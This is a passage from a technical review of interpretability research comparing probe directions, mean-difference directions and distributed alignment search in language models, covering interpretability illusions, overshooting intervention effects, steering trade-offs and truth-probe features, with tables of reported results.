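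Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This is the best evidence that the direction did not depend on anything the MLP had learned. They expect such directions in almost any MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The MLP's hidden layer will reflect the feature because it receives the residual stream as input, and the MLP's output weights can write to whatever direction the later component reads.

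The same effect may explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact being edited. ROME makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that, for example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit almost completely stopped working. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stores a fact.

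Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that the MLP direction flipped only about 4% of answers, which they count as finding nothing. They also object to measuring log odds, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure in their original paper, arguing that several components usually share such a signal, so one that reliably accounts for half of the shift matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

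The objection is stronger for factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only needs to make the model repeat the source's answer, which many directions could do. The experiments on names do not have this weakness because they used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

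Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects correct directions. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network uses the direction (0, 0, 1). The component of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this component keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion.

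That figure depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. The swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and with (0, 0.89, 0.45) the swap has the full effect. The illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, passes the test in the same way, so this result doesn't show that the test works. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and removing the inert part of any direction leaves that one. The test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network this small, but it can in GPT-2, whose MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

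A more fundamental disagreement is whether "illusion" is the right word. In our example, a swap along (0, 1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5, and one along (0, 1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −0.5. One could say that the network has two routes for c that always cancel, and the swap reveals one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically valid, and that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the proper one. They think the description is unlikely to fit real models, because it would be a strange coincidence for strong features to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer.

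On ordinary inputs h₃ is always zero, so it never causes a difference between two outputs. Makelov and colleagues' description is therefore more useful for deciding whether the network uses a direction. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as real facts about how the network is built, which is correct in the sense that the directions show what the network could do.

### Effects larger than the whole

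Even the good direction gave an odd result in GPT-2. Swapping it alone in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the model's preference, more than the 123.6% removed by swapping the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how swapping one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation.

If we split the activation space into orthogonal directions, the effects of swapping along each one add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation, exactly in a linear network and approximately otherwise. In the three-coordinate example, the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2 have effects of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. Swapping along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

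The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ, the direction in which the activation really changes, and r, the direction to which the output responds most. In the example this is (2, 1, 1)/√6. A swap along it gives the activation (1, 0.5, 0.5) and an output of 1.5, although no statement ever produces an output above 1. If θ is the angle between Δ and r, and is less than 90°, the largest possible effect of one direction is

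½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole swap.

| Angle between Δ and r | Largest effect of one direction |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.08 |
| 60° (the example) | 1.50 |
| 80° | 3.38 |

DAS normally uses a training loss that keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more likely, so it favours this halfway direction over the one in which the activation actually changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to the last activation before the output in Qwen2.5 0.5B, on a movie-review task. Swapping along the learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did, and the maximum predicted from the angle was 3.14 times.

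They tested 14 models on up to 90 tasks. At that last activation, DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation on almost all tasks, and the same was true at most places inside the networks. At some of those places, swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. When they changed only the training loss, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of the whole swap instead of maximizing its own, most of the excess disappeared. This is strong evidence that the excess came from the method rather than the network.

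This also affects published comparisons on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Any learned effect larger than that of a whole swap *at the same place* arguably needs an explanation other than the one researchers have given, namely that DAS finds the most important features. The place must match because a whole swap at only some positions in the text can itself overshoot. In Pythia 410M, swapping the activations at two words moved the output about 20% further than replacing the entire sentence did.

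### Maps that are too flexible

DAS as described here uses only rotations, so each variable must occupy a linear subspace. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, does not require this. Without that restriction, a researcher can transform the activations in any invertible way, swap one of the new coordinates and transform them back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm that solves a task then matches every network that solves it.

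The main conditions are that different inputs always give different activations, and that each layer has some activation that would produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variable and place it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map sends the new combination to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, regardless of how the network actually solves the task.

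Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models of every size they tried, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. On the object-matching task, they reached over 80% on a random network. They measured accuracy on inputs they had not used to learn the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised the training examples.

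Linear maps were more discriminating, coming close to 100% accuracy on Pythia 410M only after training had taught the model the task. But they can also find structure in a random network if it is large enough. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks on the object-matching task, accuracy was no better than chance with a small hidden layer. It rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because DAS then had many more random directions to search.

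This repeats the dispute over powerful probes, except that the map is fitted to the results of swaps instead of to labels. A more flexible map fits better but provides less information about the network, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the right degree of flexibility. Their theorem is a concern for high scores from a nonlinear map or from a linear subspace with hundreds of dimensions. It is less of a concern for a single direction, which has to be the same for every input and can change only one number.

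### Narrowing the answer

Each of these problems suggests a way to rule out some of the directions that a successful intervention leaves open.

The first is to keep the edit within the range of real activations. Steering can push v·h far outside that range, whereas a swap gives it a value that some input really produces. Even after a swap, though, the activation as a whole may be unnatural. For example, the swap along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives h₃ a value of 0.5, which no statement does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions can activate hidden pathways by taking activations outside their usual distribution. It therefore helps to check the edited activation along the directions that later layers read, as well as along v. When Makelov and colleagues made this check for the MLP direction, the layer's output distinguished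 the two name orders far more sharply after the swap than it ever did normally, and in the opposite direction.

The output should also change to the value the researcher predicted. The test is most informative when this value differs from the answers to both the base and the source. In the object-matching task, for example, combining two inputs whose answer is "true" should give "false". An intervention that damages the network or carries over the source's answer will usually fail such a test. Related outputs that do not depend on the feature should stay the same.

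Comparing a learned direction with random ones is necessary, but the test is easy to pass. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the total effect, so a random direction has on average only 1/d of it, where d is the number of dimensions. That is a third in the example, but about 0.02% in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The search chose the learned direction from all possible ones, so beating a random direction is weak evidence that the network uses the learned one. A fairer control repeats the whole search on a network with random weights, or with arbitrary labels in place of the real ones. Sutter and colleagues note that CausalGym has already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions for this purpose.

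Finally, one can compare the feature's pattern with the output's gradient. The pattern is the average of Δ when only the feature changes, and the gradient is r for an output that the feature should affect, such as the log odds between two answers. If they point the same way, a single direction both carries the feature and influences the output. A swap along that direction then has the full effect, a swap along any perpendicular direction has none, and no swap along a single direction has more than the full effect. If they point in different directions, many directions give the full effect. In the example, the pattern and gradient are 60° apart, and swaps along (1, 0, 0), the pattern (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the gradient (1, 0, 1)/√2 all have exactly the full effect.

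However, a large angle is not evidence that the network doesn't use the feature. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, a neuron whose weights cancel the noise depends heavily on the feature, although its weights are 63° from the pattern. To a first approximation, swapping the whole activation between inputs that differ only in the feature has an effect unless the angle is 90°.

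## Probe directions compared with directions found by intervention

To check a probe's direction, researchers need a standard that does not come from the probe. Some insert a known concept into the input and measure how the activations change. Others intervene along the direction and measure how the output changes. By either standard, the direction that best separates the classes usually does worse than one closer to the difference between the class means, but the studies disagree about how close is best.

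### Planted image concepts

Pahde and colleagues added concepts to images to measure how each changed a network's activations. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated pictures of birds in which exactly one body part determined the class. For each image, they subtracted the activation without the concept from the activation with it.

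They compared this measured direction with a filter and a pattern. The filter came from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between classes, and the pattern was the mean difference. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern aligned better with the measured direction, while the filter better separated images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activation's coordinates to similar ranges helped the filter, but the pattern still aligned better.

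The standard of comparison is itself a difference between activations, so it favors the mean difference. The result confirms that real networks contain the kind of unrelated variation that makes a filter point in a different direction from the pattern, but it does not show that the networks use either direction.

A sensitivity test comes closer to showing whether a network uses a concept. It takes the dot product of the gradient of a class score and the concept direction, and counts how often the result is positive. A share near 50% suggests that the concept has little influence. In the bird pictures, one body part was the only valid clue to the class, so a network that classifies them correctly has to use it. VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 showed the maximum sensitivity when the direction came from patterns, while filters understated their sensitivity. For ResNet18, every method gave the maximum.

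Pahde and colleagues also retrained the networks to ignore the planted concept by penalizing sensitivity along the concept direction. In VGG16, this cut the timestamp's estimated share of the influence on predictions from 62% to 26% when they used the pattern as the direction, but only to 54% with the best filter. On images that all had timestamps, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern and to 60% with the best filter.

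Correcting ResNet18 with the pattern cut accuracy on clean skin images from 84% to 76%, and a filter worked better than the pattern against the brightness cue (74% versus 67%). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may correlate with the brightness direction. They still recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

### Probes for belief states and birth years

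Emneby and colleagues compared regression probes with directions learned from interventions using distributed alignment search (DAS). Their first network was a four-layer toy transformer with 64-dimensional activations that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, so the researchers could calculate the correct output for any belief.

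They fitted probes for the belief state using every sequence of up to eight symbols. They then edited activations so that the probe would output a different belief, and compared the network's output with the correct output for that belief. For Llama-2-7B, they used the birth-year swaps described earlier.

In the table, "probe loss" is the squared error in predicting the feature and "intervention loss" is the squared error in the output after an edit. The belief probes span a plane, so for the toy transformer the table gives the larger of the two angles between planes.

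| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

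The unpenalised probes predicted best, but intervening along their directions had almost no effect. In Llama, the loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The DAS direction predicted birth year poorly. Birth year was scaled to have a variance of 1, so a probe loss of 0.689 means that DAS explains only 31% of the variance, compared with 75% for the ridge probe and 93% for the unpenalised one.

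Much of that 93% came from overfitting. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the unpenalised probe to 80% of the Llama prompts, its loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's loss barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. A test on new prompts would have shown that the unpenalised probe was bad in Llama, but not in the toy transformer. The unpenalised probe's squared error on held-out sequences in the toy transformer was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, but editing along its directions had virtually no effect.

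The toy transformer is an extreme case, with about 91.5% of its unpenalised probe's squared weight on one principal component. That component's variance was around 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error. In Llama, the weight was spread over many components, so a combination of them might still have affected the output. To check, the researchers ran DAS within the 100 components with the most weight and found no direction that moved the predicted decade. Those components held only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so the search left out most of the probe's direction.

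Emneby and colleagues also used interventions to choose the ridge penalty. They fitted about a dozen probes with different penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. The ridge results therefore do not show that someone who looked only at prediction accuracy would have found the same direction. In the toy transformer, that person would have chosen the unpenalised probe. For Llama, Emneby and colleagues do not report which penalty gave the best predictions on held-out prompts.

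Still, this choice cannot explain why the ridge and DAS directions agree. Each candidate was fitted only to predict birth year, and a dozen unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would all be nearly perpendicular to the DAS direction. As the penalty grew, the Llama probe turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it, so the two agreed most closely at a moderate penalty, as we would expect from the analysis of sampling noise.

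Even the best directions worked only partly. In Llama, the typical error after a swap was 2.7 decades with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS, compared with 3.7 without an intervention. These figures come from the same data that Emneby and colleagues used to fit the directions and choose the penalty.

DAS is also a fallible standard. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carried digit in addition problems. It learned subspaces from 1,024 pairs of problems, but swapping them did not work reliably on 64 new pairs. The birth-year direction has better support because ridge regression, which has a different objective, found a similar direction. The DAS training loss for this direction also penalised overshooting the source's decade, which removes one known cause of exaggerated DAS effects.

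### Truth directions and grammar

Much of the interest in using the mean difference instead of a trained probe comes from work on truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced "mass-mean probing", which uses the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They concluded, partly from interventions, that it identified truth directions better than other linear probes.

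A larger comparison, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), soon gave a different ranking. It tested seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia language models. In one task, the model has to continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". *CausalGym* swapped the activation's value along a single direction between two such sentences and measured the change in the log odds of the two continuations. It used 400 examples to find each direction and 100 others to test it.

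DAS learns from the model's outputs, so it might succeed by learning an arbitrary connection. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control task in which the two answers were "dog" and "give", and subtracted the effect on this control from the effect on the real task. The difference can exceed the effect on the real task because a swap may shift the control answers the wrong way, which makes the control effect negative.

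| Method | Effect, Pythia 1B | Effect minus control, 1B | Effect, Pythia 6.9B | Effect minus control, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Logistic probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

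DAS had by far the largest effect, but it no longer beat the probe once the control was subtracted. The logistic probe beat the mean difference in all nine models, regardless of the score used. The linear discriminant did little better than a random direction.

### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

Comparing two fixed directions cannot show whether a direction between them would work better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore tested a family of directions, using a penalty λ that gradually turns the discriminant towards the mean difference. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

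The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, success was measured by how much steering raised the likelihood of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, steering had to make positive words more likely after "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so the experiments compared all directions at the same level of side effect, defined as the average change in next-token probabilities on neutral Wikipedia sentences.

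Probing worked best with a penalty λ between τ and 3τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 when the mean difference was used as the probe direction. Steering worked best with much larger penalties, between 10τ and 316τ.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the best range for probing. The exception was truthfulness in layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model. The two ranges did not overlap in 55 of the combinations. The 60 combinations involve only three models and two datasets, so they are not independent tests, but the consistency across depths makes it unlikely that the result depends on a lucky choice of layer.

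The amount of steering effect lost by using a good probe's direction varies more. In the main experiment, the texts used to find the directions differed from the prompts used for steering, so the researchers ran another version in which the texts and prompts matched more closely. The table gives each direction's steering effect as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The "best direction" is the one that steered best on a separate set of examples.

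| Concept and model | λ = τ, main texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, main texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

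For sentiment, directions between the two ends seemed to steer much better than the mean difference, but matching the texts removed this gain in Llama and Gemma. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching instead reduced the mean difference's effect by about two thirds, so even a direction near the best probe steered better. The mean difference is therefore a good default but not always the best choice.

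A simple calculation explains most of the curve. It assumes that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The directions at λ = τ have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects lets the researchers push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them as along the mean difference. The predicted effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones. The predictions were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, which suggests that the output there also responds to something outside the mean difference.

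The gap also depends on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to trivia questions and measured the effect on wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently. Steering with the mean difference changed 44% of these answers to "I don't know" in Llama, compared with 32% for the probe direction. The figures were 30% and 28% in Qwen, and 18% for both directions in Gemma.

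### The features inside a truth probe

A truth direction may combine several features, only some of which affect the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split its layer-20 activations into features.

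One ranking of the 16,384 features used the alignment between each feature's direction and the truth direction. A second ranking used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though this is more than the 2 or so expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The random control is weak, because most SAE features are inactive on any given statement and removing them changes nothing. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between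 shared and alignment-only features was smaller. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for alignment-only features.

The following results are for groups of 16 features, except for the row in which they removed the whole truth direction.

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
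| Features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the truth direction | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The probe's score was a better guide to the important features than this study's title suggests. Selecting features by their weights alone failed because a feature can align closely with the truth direction but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for each feature's strength, the 16 features they selected flipped almost as many answers as removing the entire direction.

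Their truth direction is also closer to a pattern than to a filter, because it comes from a regression that predicts the activations from each statement's truth and whether it is negated. So the experiment does not show that a classifier's weights would have the same effect.

It is also unclear whether the model used the shared features to represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but "True" answers were more likely to flip even allowing for how many there were. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the model followed the instruction to lie more often. If about half of the statements were true, accuracy this far below 50% means that the model still had information about their truth. Removing the features seems to have weakened a tendency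 to answer "True" without erasing that information.

### Effects that a probe misses

The experiments so far mostly concern directions that decode well but have little effect. In Huang and Chang's shape-counting network, the middle-layer activations of objects showed the reverse pattern, affecting the answer but decoding poorly. Probes recovered the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but transplanting that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

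Tests with more objects suggest that each object's middle-layer activation carries part of the information about the count, and that later layers combine these parts. The researchers took an image with four objects, removed all but a rectangle, and transplanted the rectangle's original activation back in, which raised the answer from one to two. Transplanting a square as well raised it to three in some layers, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares restored the answer to four.

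The mismatch is less puzzling because the probe had to choose among ten counts using a single patch, while a transplant only had to move the network from one answer to another. The probes also had only about 750 training images for activations with 768 dimensions, which makes a weak signal hard to learn. Huang and Chang observed the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all using one trained network.

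*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that editing activations along a single direction in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text, had a far larger effect than edits of the same size along 100 other directions. But the direction decoded poorly. It distinguished navigation problems from Boolean logic problems with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions and 100% for a probe on the full activation.

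Even random directions detect a problem's type well because its wording reveals the type. A direction that fails to detect the type may still track something that both kinds of problem involve. The study found that such directions were also weak at decoding a problem's state within each task, but another feature could still explain the effect.

### Why the rankings differ

The results conflict most clearly over trained probes and the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark favoured the mean difference for truth, and Sadeghi and Becker's results mostly agree, but in CausalGym, Arora and colleagues found that the logistic probe did better. This may be partly because "probe" refers to different estimators. They used the scikit-learn library, whose logistic regression penalises long weight vectors by default, and for most models they reported the better of two settings. Their probe is therefore probably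 more like Emneby and colleagues' ridge probe than the unpenalised one.

The regularisation penalty can change a probe's direction greatly with little effect on its training accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic truth probes with penalties ranging from none to strong, and all were 98% to 100% accurate on the training data. The unpenalised and most strongly penalised probes shared only 7% of the features that ranked in the top 30 for either one.

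The discriminant's failure in CausalGym fits the same account, because the discriminant also gives large weights to directions with little variance. Having few training examples makes this worse but is not the whole cause. Activations in the smallest Pythia model have 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 400 training examples, and the discriminant still scored only 0.11, against 1.16 for the logistic probe. Sentences built from templates differ in few ways, which may leave many directions with very little variance.

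The ranking also depends on the causal measure, as Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example shows for swaps. The table gives the effect of a swap between the two class means as a percentage of the effect of swapping the whole activation. One component reads only channel 1, and the other has the same weights as the filter.

| Direction swapped | Component with weights (1, 0) | Component with weights (1, 2) |
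|---|---|---|
| Filter, (1, 2) | 20% | 100% |
| Ridge probe, (1, 1) | 50% | 150% |
| Ridge probe with a larger penalty, (1, 0.26) | 94% | 142% |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |

The mean difference transfers exactly the full effect whether the component ignores channel 2 or uses it to cancel noise, as the probe does. Every other direction does worse in the first case, and a moderately penalised probe overshoots in the second. CausalGym's score has no upper limit, so overshooting counts as success, and a probe can beat the mean difference there without better describing how the feature changes the activation. Emneby and colleagues' measure penalises overshooting, but even DAS fell well short of the target decade, so a direction with a larger effect could still score better.

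When steering at a fixed side effect, the experimenter chooses how far to move the activations, so a filter cannot fail this test merely because activations vary little along it. Sadeghi and Becker's results therefore provide separate evidence that, for truthfulness at least, outputs usually respond more to the mean difference than to the parts of a probe that cancel noise. But steering still provides weaker evidence than a swap does about the network's ordinary processing.

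Leakage from correlated concepts does not seem to explain the conflict. It should hurt the mean difference less in CausalGym, where sentences differ only in the relevant grammatical feature, than for truthfulness, where true and false answers to real questions can differ in many ways. Yet the mean difference did worse than the probe in CausalGym and mostly did better for truthfulness. The conflict could instead come from differences in the estimator, the concept or the causal measure. These studies cannot separate those causes because none of them tested the same directions in the same model with both swaps and steering.
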